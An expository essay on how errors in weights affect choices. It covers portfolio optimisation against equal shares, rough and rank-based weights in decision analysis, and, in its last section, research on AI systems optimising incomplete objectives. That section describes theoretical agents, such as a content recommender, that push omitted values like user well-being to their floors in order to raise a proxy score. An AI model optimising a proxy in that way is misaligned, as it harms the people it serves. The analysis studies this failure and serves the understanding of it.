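Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, had already argued that optimisers tend to maximise the effects of errors in their inputs, and that an unconstrained one can do worse than giving every asset the same share. The optimiser buys a lot of the assets whose returns the investor overestimates, and avoids or sells short those she underestimates. Her errors therefore don't average out over the portfolio, whereas they would if she had picked the shares without looking at the forecasts. New Frontier Advisors' *Efficient Asset Management*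 (1998), from Michaud's own firm, describes the result as small errors in the inputs becoming large errors in the portfolio.

Mark Kritzman, a finance researcher who also works in the investment industry, dismissed this as hype in a 2006 article, based on two worked examples. Michaud's 2019 comment on the article disputed his dismissal. The two-asset table suggests how both could be partly right. Errors in distinguishing between nearly identical assets produce absurd-looking portfolios, but these may still be good if the investor has limits on her positions. Without those limits, a small error can take away much of the value.

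Michaud considered optimisation better than many improvised methods at combining an investor's goals with her constraints, and he did not want investors to abandon it. A milder remedy is to make the inputs less extreme. *Massaging Mean-Variance Inputs* tested this on stock, bond and cash indexes from several countries, using Stein estimation, which moves each estimate partway towards a common value. Every version of the adjustment beat optimisation with the raw estimates, and the adjusted portfolios had higher average returns and less variance.

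### Fourteen models against equal shares

The rival that Michaud mentioned goes back to about the fourth century, when Rabbi Issac bar Aha advised people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand. Economists call an equal split among N assets the 1/N rule, and it requires no data or optimisation.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal weighting with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. Several of the models were designed to cope with estimation error. Each model estimated its inputs from a window of past months, typically 120, and chose a portfolio. The researchers recorded that portfolio's return in the following month, moved the window forward and repeated the process. They judged each model by its Sharpe ratio, certainty-equivalent return and turnover, the amount of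 trading it required.

None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal shares. In the 2006 draft, the best Sharpe ratios came from a model that bans short selling, minimises variance and ignores expected returns. Even that model had no statistically significant advantage over equal shares in any of the seven datasets. Unconstrained models that tried to allow for estimation error did much worse than models that banned short selling.

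DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the basic Markowitz method would need before it could be expected to beat an equal split among the assets. With figures typical of the American stock market, the answer was about 3,000 months for 25 assets and about 6,000 months for 50. The second figure, 500 years, has become a popular story about the power of simple rules, but Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, warns that the research behind it is messier. The amount of data needed would change with the market and the number of assets. In DeMiguel and colleagues' simulations, even the models designed to cope with estimation error needed only moderately less data than the basic method.

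Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derive nearly the same figures from theory. Let S be the best possible monthly Sharpe ratio, and let η be the number of assets divided by the number of months of data. When both numbers are large, the basic method achieves approximately this fraction of S:

√[(1 − η) / (1 + η/S²)]

They set S at 0.144, close to the value for the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and suppose that equal shares achieve 85% of it. Putting 25 assets into the formula gives the following:

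| Months of data | Share of the best Sharpe ratio achieved |
| --- | --- |
| 120 | 27% |
| 600 | 57% |
| 3,205 | 85% |

With ten years of data, the optimiser performs much worse than a rule that uses no data, and it still performs worse with fifty years.

### Why equal shares do so well

A proof by Yuan and Zhou helps explain the 85%. Equal shares approach the best possible Sharpe ratio as the number of assets grows, if a single common factor, such as the overall market, drives all the expected returns and the assets' separate swings can cancel out. An equal mix of many assets is then almost the same as holding the common factor. In their simulations, where the best annual Sharpe ratio was 0.5, equal shares achieved 0.41 with five assets, 0.48 with 25 and 0.50 with 100. Many different portfolios must be nearly as good as the best one in such a market, so the maximum is flat.

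Real stocks fit this picture only partly. Yuan and Zhou sorted the S&P 500 stocks into groups by size and chose the best portfolio with hindsight. Its annual Sharpe ratio was 0.97 with ten groups and 1.63 with 100, while a portfolio split equally among the groups had a ratio between 0.5 and 0.6. They take the gap as evidence that more than one factor is at work. But some of the gap must be luck, because a portfolio chosen with hindsight also fits chance patterns in past returns. With 100 groups and their 778 months of data, hindsight would produce a ratio of about 1.4 even if the best portfolio's true ratio were only 0.5. With ten groups it would produce about 0.64, so a real gap probably remains there.

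Equal shares can therefore do better than estimated ones either because the choice of shares hardly matters or because it matters a lot but nobody can find the right shares in time. Only the first case supports Tyler's view that the weighting makes relatively little difference. In the second, an investor who uses equal shares still loses a good deal compared with someone who knew the true numbers, though less than one who uses estimated shares.

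### The case for optimising anyway

Kritzman, Page and Turkington argued in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that studies favouring equal shares had used poor forecasts, because they estimated expected returns from short rolling samples, which often produce implausible numbers. With longer samples, or other simple but sensible expectations, optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones. Kritzman and colleagues restated the argument in September 2025, adding that a preference for equal shares implies that all information about returns, risks and correlations is worthless.

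That last step goes too far, because information can be useful and still do harm if an optimiser treats it as exact. The two sides disagree less on the main point than their titles suggest, since DeMiguel and colleagues also concluded that expected returns were the weakest input and needed better estimates. But longer samples aren't enough. By Yuan and Zhou's formula, an unconstrained investor who estimates 25 returns separately would get 57% of the best ratio even with fifty years of data. She also needs to limit her positions, or to start from expectations that don't treat every past difference between assets as real.

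Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, argued instead that the 2009 study's research design concentrated on portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme turnover. They proposed simpler active strategies, such as giving each asset a larger share when its recent volatility is low, and reported that these beat equal shares even after high trading costs. Such a strategy ignores correlations and never sells short, so it can't bet on tiny differences between nearly identical assets.

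Better forecasts also help. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (*In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, 2019) found that investors with only modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from the mean-variance approach, after trading costs and on data that the optimiser had not seen. The equal-weighting portfolio may also owe some of its record to factors other than estimation error. According to Reasonable Deviations' *In Defense of Optimisation*, a reader's notes on the 2010 article, the portfolio leans towards smaller companies, and regular rebalancing profits when prices swing back.

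### Newer tests

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the 2009 study with returns up to 2023, a period that included the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. They charged 0.5% of the amount traded. These are some of the monthly Sharpe ratios when models used 120 months of data:

| Dataset (number of assets) | Equal shares | Optimised, short selling allowed | Optimised, no short selling | Optimised with hindsight |
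| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US sectors (11) | 0.219 | 0.140 | 0.248 | 0.486 |
| US industries (11) | 0.221 | 0.065 | 0.138 | 0.547 |
| Country indexes (9) | 0.092 | 0.044 | 0.134 | 0.273 |
| US market and two factors (3) | 0.152 | 0.124 | 0.163 | 0.171 |
| Stocks grouped by size and value (21) | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.219 | 0.479 |
| The same groups with more factors (24) | 0.194 | 0.422 | 0.217 | 0.695 |

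No strategy significantly beat equal shares on every dataset and measure, although more strategies did so in at least one case than in the original study. The unconstrained optimiser did worse than equal shares on four datasets but had more than double their Sharpe ratio on the last. However, a portfolio's Sharpe ratio doesn't fall when its positions are far too large. On that last dataset, the unconstrained optimiser's certainty-equivalent return was 0.34% a month, compared with 0.80% for equal shares. On the industry dataset it was −142% a month, equivalent to losing more than the whole investment.

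Banning short selling raised the industry figure from −142% to 0.66%, close to the 0.84% from equal shares. On the other five datasets, the optimiser with the ban had a higher certainty-equivalent return than equal shares, and each difference was statistically significant at the lenient 10% level. The last two datasets share most of their assets, so these are fewer than five independent successes. Still, this is a respectable record for a method that estimated expected returns from only ten years of data.

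Methods that build caution into the optimiser have had some success. *Portfolio Optimization with Estimation Errors* tests robust optimisation, which prepares for bad cases within a range of possible returns for each asset, and reports that some versions outperform the classical Markowitz model. Yuan and Zhou beat equal shares by blending them with an optimised portfolio when there were few assets relative to the months of data. When there were many assets, they had to add portfolios built from known market anomalies or machine-learning forecasts, and they warn that such profits may not last.

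The choice of data can also bias a comparison that uses only a few datasets. In *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, Li examined 13 optimising rules whose inventors claimed they beat equal shares. Li first tested the rules on a standard dataset of 25 stock portfolios, and also developed a test that combines each rule's performance over many datasets.

For an agent that gathers resources, the harm from a slight error in weights depends mainly on whether the agent can take the equivalent of a short position. An agent that only stockpiles gold, energy and land can't hold a negative amount of any of them. If it slightly overrates one of two resources that do nearly the same job, it will hold too much of that one, which will make little difference to its owner. An agent that can borrow one resource to buy more of the other has no such limit, and the same error can lead it to owe several times what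 it owns.

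## Do rough weights choose as well as exact ones?

Decision analysts help people choose a car, a graduate student or an energy policy by scoring each option on every item that matters and taking a weighted sum of the scores. People usually can't check these weights against later results, the way investors can check their forecasts. Finding the weights can also be slow. *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement* (Newman, 1976) mentions an energy study with eleven items in which the analyst Ralph Keeney needed eight hours to assess one person's utility function. In the 1970s several psychologists argued that much of this work was unnecessary.

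### Flat maxima in decision analysis

Flat maxima, where a choice near the best one does almost as well, were already familiar by then. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) wrote in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* that researchers had rediscovered them "perhaps a dozen times", usually with dismay. Winterfeldt and Edwards were studying experiments that pay people for correct judgements, and they worried that the pay gave people little reason to choose carefully.

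In a yes-no task, a person hears noise that may contain a faint tone and has to say whether the tone is there. The evidence is never conclusive, so she answers yes when it exceeds some cutoff. If the tone is present half the time and both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the best cutoff is midway between the average evidence with the tone and the average without it. Winterfeldt and Edwards calculated that a cutoff one standard deviation (the typical spread of the evidence from trial to trial) away from the best one would cost her about 10% or less of her expected earnings.

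The right cutoff depends on how much weight a person gives to each kind of error. Someone who thinks that missing a tone is worse than a false alarm will say yes on weaker evidence, so a cutoff that is wrong for one person can be right for another. The following figures are a new calculation for a person who earns a cent for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. In this calculation, the average evidence with the tone is two standard deviations from the average without it.

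| Error in the cutoff (standard deviations) | Equivalent error in the relative cost of the two mistakes | Correct answers | Loss of earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 84.1% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 times | 83.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 times | 81.2% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 7.4 times | 73.9% | 12% |
| 2 | 55 times | 57.9% | 31% |

If she treats one mistake as nearly three times as bad as the other, when they are equally bad, she loses 3.4%. That percentage understates the loss, because even a person who ignores the noise and flips a coin is right half the time. Listening can therefore add only 34 percentage points, and a cutoff that is off by one standard deviation loses 10 of them, or 30% of the gain. Winterfeldt and Edwards also saw this problem and suggested measuring losses against the range between guessing and the best strategy.

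They got similar results for a task in which people judge which of two stimuli is brighter. If the best cutoff is a probability of one half, any cutoff between one quarter and three quarters loses at most about 8%. A person who picks a new cutoff at random on every trial loses no more than 12%.

They called flat maxima inevitable only for scoring rules that pay people for honest probability estimates. Under one common rule, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance but reports 60% loses about 1.3% of her expected payment. They also conceded that small percentages can matter, since 1% of a billion-dollar decision is ten million dollars.

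### Equal weights as a way to predict

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that a weighted sum often predicts well even if its weights weren't chosen by a method designed to find the best ones. He called such models "improper". Their weights might be equal, random or based on a hunch.

One of Dawes's datasets covered 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. Faculty rated the students on a five-point scale in 1969, and Dawes tried to predict the ratings from three facts in their applications: their score on a standard admissions test, their undergraduate grades, and how selective their college had been. He compared equal weights with regression, the usual statistical method for finding weights that best fit past cases. To test the regression weights fairly, he fitted them on half the students and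 checked them on others.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with later faculty ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.48 |
| Regression weights | 0.38 |
| Admissions committee's own ratings | 0.19 |

A correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction and 0 would be useless, so none of these is very good. The committee's figure is also uncertain, because Dawes could base it on only 23 of the students. With 111 students, a correlation of 0.48 is typically off by about 0.07 by chance, so equal weights may not be better than regression here. But equal weights did at least as well without requiring any past data.

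Regression can do worse than equal weights because weights estimated from a small sample partly fit its random variation. Optimised portfolios can do worse than equal shares for the same reason. Dawes estimated that regression needs as many as 15 or 20 cases for each item to do better than equal weights.

Rough weights still need the right signs. Dawes and John Howard predicted how happy couples were by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Of 30 happily married couples, only two argued more often than they had sex, whereas all 12 unhappy couples did. Adding the two rates instead would have counted arguments as a sign of happiness. When the signs are right, even random weights can be good enough. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) had already reviewed several situations in which such weights predicted better than human judges.

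In 1975 Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth suggested that estimating weights wasn't worth the trouble in most prediction problems, provided each item could be scored so that higher scores went with higher outcomes. Howard Wainer's "It don't make no nevermind" argued much the same in 1976. He calculated that if the true weights on two items could be anything from 25% to 75%, equal weights would on average lose at most 2.1% of the variance that the best weights could explain.

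These results also depend on how the items are related to each other. Suppose that two items have the same spread, that their correlation is r, and that their true weights are w and 1 − w. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives a formula for the correlation between the true scores and the equal-weight scores, which simplifies to

√[(1 + r)/2] / √[1 − 2w(1 − w)(1 − r)]

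If one item really deserves three times the weight of the other, the formula gives these values:

| Correlation between the items | Correlation between true and equal-weight scores |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 |
| −0.93 | 0.36 |

If two items aren't negatively correlated, scores based on equal weights have a correlation of at least 0.71 with the true scores, however lopsided the true weights are. The correlation can stay this high with more items. Newman considered uncorrelated items whose true weights are 1, 2, 3 and so on. With ten such items, equal weights reproduce 79% of the variance in the true scores, and by his formula the figure never falls below 75%, however many items there are.

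### When the clearly worse options drop out

Someone making a choice only needs to find the best option, whereas a prediction has to be roughly right about every applicant, including those no committee would admit. In an invented example, a buyer can buy one of eight sites, each producing some gold and some energy. She values a unit of gold three times as much as a unit of energy, so her true weights are 0.75 for gold and 0.25 for energy.

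| Site | Gold | Energy | True score | Equal-weight score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 4 | 8.50 | 7.0 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 7.75 | 7.5 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 7.00 | 8.0 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 5.25 | 5.5 |
| E | 4 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.5 |
| F | 2 | 4 | 2.50 | 3.0 |
| G | 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| H | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Across all eight sites, the correlation between gold and energy is 0.58, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.97. Both sets of scores put A, B and C at the top and rank the other five sites in the same order, so equal weights are excellent by the standards of prediction.

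But the owner would never buy D, E, F, G or H, because for each of them another site produces at least as much of both goods and more of at least one. Decision analysts call such options dominated. As long as she wants more of both goods, she can reject them without knowing any weights. On the shortlist of A, B and C, more gold always means less energy, and the correlation between the two is now −1. Equal weights rank these three sites in reverse order, so an owner who uses them buys C instead of A and loses 1.5 out of 8.5, or 18%.

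She would have bought C from the full list too. The correlation was high, at 0.97, because equal weights separate the good sites from the bad ones, which she could do without weights.

McClelland gives another reason to expect negative correlations. In real decisions, people often have to give up one good thing to get another. For example, commuters who want to save money usually have to spend more time travelling. If k items are all equally correlated with one another, the correlation can't be lower than −1/(k − 1). This limit gets closer to zero as items are added, from −0.33 for four items to −0.14 for eight.

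These weaker correlations can still make equal weights useless. One of McClelland's examples is a Massachusetts school board that had to divide a fixed budget among language arts, mathematics, science and social studies. Across its six proposed budgets, the average correlation was −0.33. With equal weights, every proposal gets the same score, because the four amounts always add up to the fixed budget. An agent that spends a fixed budget on resources at one dollar a unit has the same problem, because every combination it can buy contains the same number of units.

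### How much value the wrong weights lose

Disagreement about the ranking can exaggerate how much value rough weights lose. McClelland considers a large set of options spread along a quarter circle, like the earlier curve of gold and energy, which gives the two items a correlation of −0.93. When the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights explain only about 12% of the variance in the true scores, but the option they select has about 90% of the best option's value. Reversing the true weights by mistake loses 40% of the best option's value.

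He varies the shape of the trade-off with the equation xᵃ + yᵃ = 1. When a is close to 1, the curve is nearly a straight line, and each gain on one item requires an almost equal sacrifice on the other. When a is 8, one option is good on both items, scoring 0.92 out of 1 on each. Applying his formula to true weights of 0.75 and 0.25 gives these losses:

| Trade-off | Equal weights | Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 | Reversed weights |
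| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly straight (a = 1.1) | 29% | under 0.1% | 67% |
| Quarter circle (a = 2) | 11% | 1.0% | 40% |
| Nearly square (a = 8) | 1.8% | 0.2% | 7.5% |

Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 are also wrong, because they make the first item twice as important instead of three times. The loss is small because these weights put the items in the right order and the true weights are far apart. In the nearly straight case, someone who knows which item is more important could even ignore the other and lose almost nothing.

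Real choices usually involve fewer options, so the losses are less smooth. In the 1970s the Denver police department had to choose handgun ammunition, and experts scored 80 bullets on how likely each was to stop a person from returning fire and how unlikely it was to kill that person. The correlation between the two scores was −0.98. Whatever the weights, only three bullets could rank first. On scales from 0 to 1, their scores for stopping and for not killing were (0, 1), (0.28, 0.86) and (1, 0).

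With equal weights, the middle bullet scores highest. If the true weight on stopping is 0.7, that bullet scores 0.45 and the best one scores 0.70, so the loss is 35%. If the true weight is between 0.33 and 0.54, the middle bullet is the best choice. Dawes discussed this decision as a practical application of equal weights, whereas McClelland used it to warn against them. Which of them is right depends on how the city values the two items.

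Newman tested equal weights on a choice with many more items. The Automobile Club of Southern California had scored 24 cars on eleven items, from fuel economy, worth up to 20 points, to a small turning circle, worth up to 3. Several items conflicted. For instance, cars with better fuel economy tended to be noisier inside, slower to accelerate and less safe in a crash.

Under the club's weights, the Volvo 164E was the best car, with 68 points. Equal weights put the BMW 530i just ahead of the Volvo in first place, but under the club's weights the BMW scored only 59 points and tied for eighth. Choosing the BMW therefore loses 13% of the Volvo's score. That percentage depends on where the scale starts, and here zero points meant a car that barely met the club's minimum standards. The worst car on the list scored 44 points, so the loss is more than a third of the range between the worst car and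 the best.

### Weights from a ranking alone

Newman also tried weights based only on the order of importance. With eleven items, the most important gets a weight of 11, the next gets 10, and so on down to 1 for the last. These rank weights put the Volvo first, as the club's weights did, and McClelland cites this as a success. But Newman's results by price are more mixed. The figures in brackets are points on the club's weights.

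| Price | Club's best car | Equal weights | Rank weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under $5,000 | Datsun 610 (58) | Datsun 610 (58) | AMC Matador (53) |
| $5,000 to $6,000 | VW Dasher and Toyota Corona Mark II (61) | Toyota Corona Mark II (61) | Toyota Corona Mark II (61) |
| Over $6,000 | Volvo 164E (68) | BMW 530i (59) | Volvo 164E (68) |

Someone shopping for a cheap car would have lost 9% by using rank weights and nothing by using equal weights. This is only one set of cars, and the club's own weights were partly a matter of judgement. But the example shows that putting the weights in the right order doesn't guarantee the right choice, particularly when several items conflict.

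There is a more principled way to turn a ranking into numbers. With two items, the larger weight must lie between 0.5 and 1, so if every value in that range is equally likely, the average is 0.75. For n items, averaging over all the sets of weights that fit the ranking gives the i-th most important item a weight of

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

Rank-order centroid weights are the average of all the sets of weights that fit a given ranking. For four items they are 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. Because each option's score is a weighted sum, its average score over all those sets equals its score at the average weights. Someone who knows only the ranking, and considers every set of weights that fits it equally likely, therefore gets the highest expected score by choosing the option that scores highest with the centroid weights.

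Ward Edwards and Hutton Barron used these weights in a 1994 decision procedure called SMARTER. They estimated that it performed about 98% as well as a version that asked people for numerical weights. In simulated decisions, centroid weights picked the best option about 75% to 87% of the time, depending on the setup. Barron and Bruce Barrett compared several ranking formulas in 1996 and found that centroid weights gave the most accurate choices. Such simulations usually draw the true weights from the same even spread that the centroid averages over, which favors centroid weights.

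The eight sites give similar figures. Suppose the owner knows only that gold is worth more to her than energy. The centroid weight on gold is 0.75, so she buys A. A is the best choice whenever the true weight is above 0.6, which is 80% of the range from 0.5 to 1. Averaged over the whole range, she loses about 1.2% of the best site's value. With equal weights, she would buy C, which is best in only 20% of the range, and lose 19% on average.

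A ranking also helps with the portfolio of gold, energy, land and water, whose true weights were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Equal spending lost the owner about 10% of her budget, and centroid weights would lose her 3.5%. Newman's rank weights would lose her nothing, because 4, 3, 2 and 1 happen to match the true proportions. The best formula therefore depends on how unequal the true weights tend to be, which a ranking doesn't show.

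People may also get the ranking wrong, most often when two items are nearly equal in importance. On the quarter circle, someone who reverses true weights of 0.55 and 0.45 loses only 2%. The loss can be much larger when there are only a few, very different options. A city that put a weight of 0.6 on stopping power when the true weight was 0.4 would choose the wrong bullet and lose 36%. The city's choice changes only at weights of 0.33 and 0.54, so before arguing over exact numbers, it could decide whether its weight is below 0.33, between the two, or above 0.54.

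## What happens when the objective leaves something out?

The Denver police could argue about the weight on stopping power because both things they cared about were on their list. If they had scored the bullets on stopping power alone, they would have bought the deadliest of the three contenders, and no debate about weights would have revealed the mistake. Equal weights and rank-order centroid weights can't reveal a missing objective either, since both methods only assign weights to the objectives already listed.

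*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what an optimiser does when its objective leaves out some of what a person values. In the model, a person values several items and always wants more of each, but a resource limit stops her from having unlimited amounts of everything. Each item also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. She relies on a robot to change the world for her, and its objective covers only some of the items because she can't list or measure them all. She knows only that the robot moves step by step towards the highest score its objective allows.

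One of their examples is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. Attention is finite, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. The figures below come from a new calculation, in which the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being and none of the four amounts can fall below zero.

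| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | System's score | Designers' true total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (start) | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 (end) | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The true total rises at first, because the designers started with too little revenue and engagement, and then falls below its starting level. The last step is the most wasteful, adding 0.14 to the system's score while the designers lose 1.86.

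### Why missing items fall to their floors

Suppose the system has reached its highest possible score while diversity is still above its floor. It could then reduce diversity a little without changing its score, and use the users' attention this frees to increase revenue. That would raise its score, so the score wasn't the highest possible. The same argument applies to every item missing from the objective, so if the system settles on a best outcome, all the missing items must be at their floors.

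This proof doesn't depend on the weights of the listed items, so correcting them would not help. It does require the items to compete for a shared resource, because a robot that can't trade diversity for revenue gains nothing by reducing diversity.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that the final outcome may not be bad. Whether it is bad depends on how low the floors are and how much the person cares about what she lost.

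### A wrong weight and a missing item

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) distinguishes two kinds of simplified objective. A subset proxy leaves some items out. The other kind includes every item but simplifies how they combine, for example by adding x and y with equal weights when nobody knows the true weights. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results cover only subset proxies.

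One of Neth's examples allows a direct comparison. An owner values happiness, x, and beauty, y, and her true utility is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of either uses twice as much of the resource as the one before. She does best with 3.32 of each, which gives a utility of 6.64. Neth considers an agent that maximises x alone. The rows with wrong weights are new calculations.

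| Weights on x and y | x chosen | y chosen | True utility | Budget-equivalent loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 0 |
| 1.2 and 0.8 | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 | 2% |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 3.91 | 2.32 | 6.23 | 13% |
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 | 40% |
| 1.9 and 0.1 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 56% |
| y omitted | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 56% |

Errors of 20% in both weights are equivalent to losing 2% of the owner's budget of 20 units of resource, and leaving out beauty is equivalent to losing more than half of it. The utility losses are 0.06 and 2.40, respectively. Adding beauty to the list is therefore worth about forty times as much to her as correcting the weights of 1.2 and 0.8.

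An agent that puts 19 times as much weight on x as on y does exactly as badly as one that ignores y, but only because y can't fall below zero. If the floor were −10, the agent that ignores y would push y down to −10, and true utility would be −5.68. With a floor of −100, true utility would be −95.68. The agent that ignores y would give up the last 90 units of beauty to gain less than a ten-thousandth of a unit of happiness. The agent with weights of 1.9 and 0.1 would still stop at 4.25, because even a small weight on y makes it refuse such a trade.

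A very wrong weight can still be disastrous. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied objectives that rise with every item the owner values but may trade the items off at the wrong rates. They prove that for any outcome in which nobody can increase one item without reducing another, some such objective leads a strong enough optimiser to that outcome or arbitrarily close to it. In one of their examples, a restaurant's agent has an objective that rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it serves as many meals as it can and lets satisfaction fall to nothing.

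The worst such outcome in Neth's example is 4.25, so including both items guarantees the owner no more than omitting one. But Cross and colleagues put no limit on how wrong the trade-off rates may be, and they prove only that bad objectives exist, not that they are likely. With a floor of −10, the weights would have to differ by a factor of about 20,000 before the agent pushed beauty down to that floor. If the weights are right to within 10% and amounts can't be negative, the earlier guarantee of 82% still holds.

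### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also asked when an incomplete objective is certain to make the person arbitrarily badly off. Their answer depends on a condition called compactness. For any level of utility, however low, the set of outcomes that respect the resource limit and are at least that good must be closed and bounded, ignoring the floors for now. In plain words, if the robot pushes any item far enough up or down, the outcome becomes either impossible or worse than the chosen level.

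If this condition holds, then for any incomplete objective and any level of utility, the robot ends up at or below that level if the floor for some missing item is low enough. If the condition fails, the robot can maximize its score on some incomplete objective without this happening.

The condition typically holds when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an item's sensitivity as the utility a person gains from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. If the sensitivity of every item falls towards zero as the item increases, and some technical conditions hold, trades that were worthwhile at first eventually become bad. Happiness and beauty fit this description because each extra unit takes more resources than the last.

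Neth gives an example in which the condition fails. The limit is x + y ≤ 5, the owner's true utility is x + 2y, and the agent's objective includes only y. The agent chooses five units of y and none of x, as the owner would. If x could fall below zero, she would want the agent to reduce it further, because each unit of x given up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. But the result depends on which item is missing. If the objective included only x, her utility would be 5 instead of 10, or −95 if y could fall to −100.

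### Neth's objections and his alternative

Neth objects that the theorem doesn't show that an incomplete objective will actually make anyone worse off, because the real floors may not be low enough. Suppose the owner starts with two units each of happiness and beauty. Her utility is 4, and an agent that maximises happiness alone raises it to 4.25, even though compactness holds. If the floor for beauty were −1 instead of zero, her utility would fall to 3.29.

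Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If no outcome can be worse than, say, −100, then the set of outcomes at least that good includes every possible outcome, even those in which some item has fallen without limit, so the set isn't bounded, as compactness requires. Yet an owner whose utility has a lower limit can still be harmed. In Neth's example, x + y is passed through a function that squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. The agent makes the same choices as before, and the owner's utility falls only from 0.9987 to 0.9859, but the budget-equivalent loss is still 56%.

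Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about unlimited losses, so it has to exclude utilities with a lower limit. Neth's complaint matters more to people who would use the theorem to explain ordinary failures, such as a university department that maximises its number of publications and ends up with many versions of the same paper.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also derive catastrophes from bounded utility, keeping the true reward between −1 and 1. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between what a capable agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal and what an agent would achieve by acting with no knowledge of the world. They prove that avoiding catastrophe may require a designer to supply an enormous amount of information about what she values. But the proof assumes that the value of one outcome,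 or one group of similar outcomes, can't be used to infer anything about the value of any other. An owner of gold, energy, land and water whose utility has a known form would need to supply much less information, because three ratios between weights determine how she ranks every possible bundle.

In place of compactness, Neth proposes two conditions about how much the missing items matter:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every outcome that is best for the owner, at least one missing item is above its floor.
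- **Actual Balance:** at least one missing item is above its floor now, and every possible outcome with that item at its floor is worse than the present.

If Minimal Balance holds, an agent that pushes all the missing items to their floors can't reach a best outcome. Under Actual Balance, the stronger condition, the agent eventually leaves the owner worse off than if it had done nothing. Both conditions allow the owner's utility to have a lower limit. Minimal Balance requires only that some outcomes are best, and Actual Balance requires only that the owner can compare outcomes with the present.

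The happiness and beauty example always satisfies Minimal Balance, because the best outcome includes 3.32 units of beauty. Whether it satisfies Actual Balance depends on the starting point. An owner who starts with three units of each has a utility of 6, which is more than the 4.25 she could get without beauty, so the agent will harm her. If she starts with two units of each, her utility is 4, which is less than 4.25, so the agent will help her.

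Actual Balance is the claim that losing the omitted item entirely would be worse than the present, whatever the owner got in return. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it also makes the claim easy to apply. For example, Tim Tyler's portfolio omits the owner's health. If she would refuse any quantity of resources in exchange for the worst possible health, and the agent can turn her health into resources, she should expect to end up worse off. If the portfolio instead omits one of two nearly identical metals, she probably shouldn't worry.

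### When a missing item destroys all the value

The difference between health and a spare metal is how easily something else can replace them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this, and it leads to a simple formula for the cost of an omission. Take the standard utility function with the same σ for every pair of goods, and suppose σ is above 1 and every good costs $1 a unit. The agent divides its budget in proportion to wᵢ^σ. Write S for the sum w₁^σ + … + wₙ^σ. Putting the purchases into the utility function gives

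best value = budget × S^(1/(σ − 1))

If an item would have received a share s of the spending, leaving it out reduces S to (1 − s)S. The agent then divides the whole budget correctly among the remaining items, and the owner keeps this fraction of the value:

(1 − s)^(1/(σ − 1))

The table shows the value she keeps for items of different sizes. For comparison, the last column, calculated with the earlier approximation, shows what she keeps if the list is complete but the weights are typically 10% off.

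| σ | Omitted item's share is 1% | Share is 10% | Share is 40% | Nothing omitted, weights 10% off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 99.7% | 97% | 88% | 97.5% |
| 2 | 99% | 90% | 60% | 99% |
| 1.1 | 90% | 35% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| 1 or below | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.5% or more |

When σ is higher, goods are closer substitutes, so the owner loses more from wrong weights but less from a missing good. At σ = 5, omitting a good with a 10% share causes about as much loss as getting all the weights 10% wrong. At σ = 1.1, the omission causes more than a hundred times as much loss as the weight errors.

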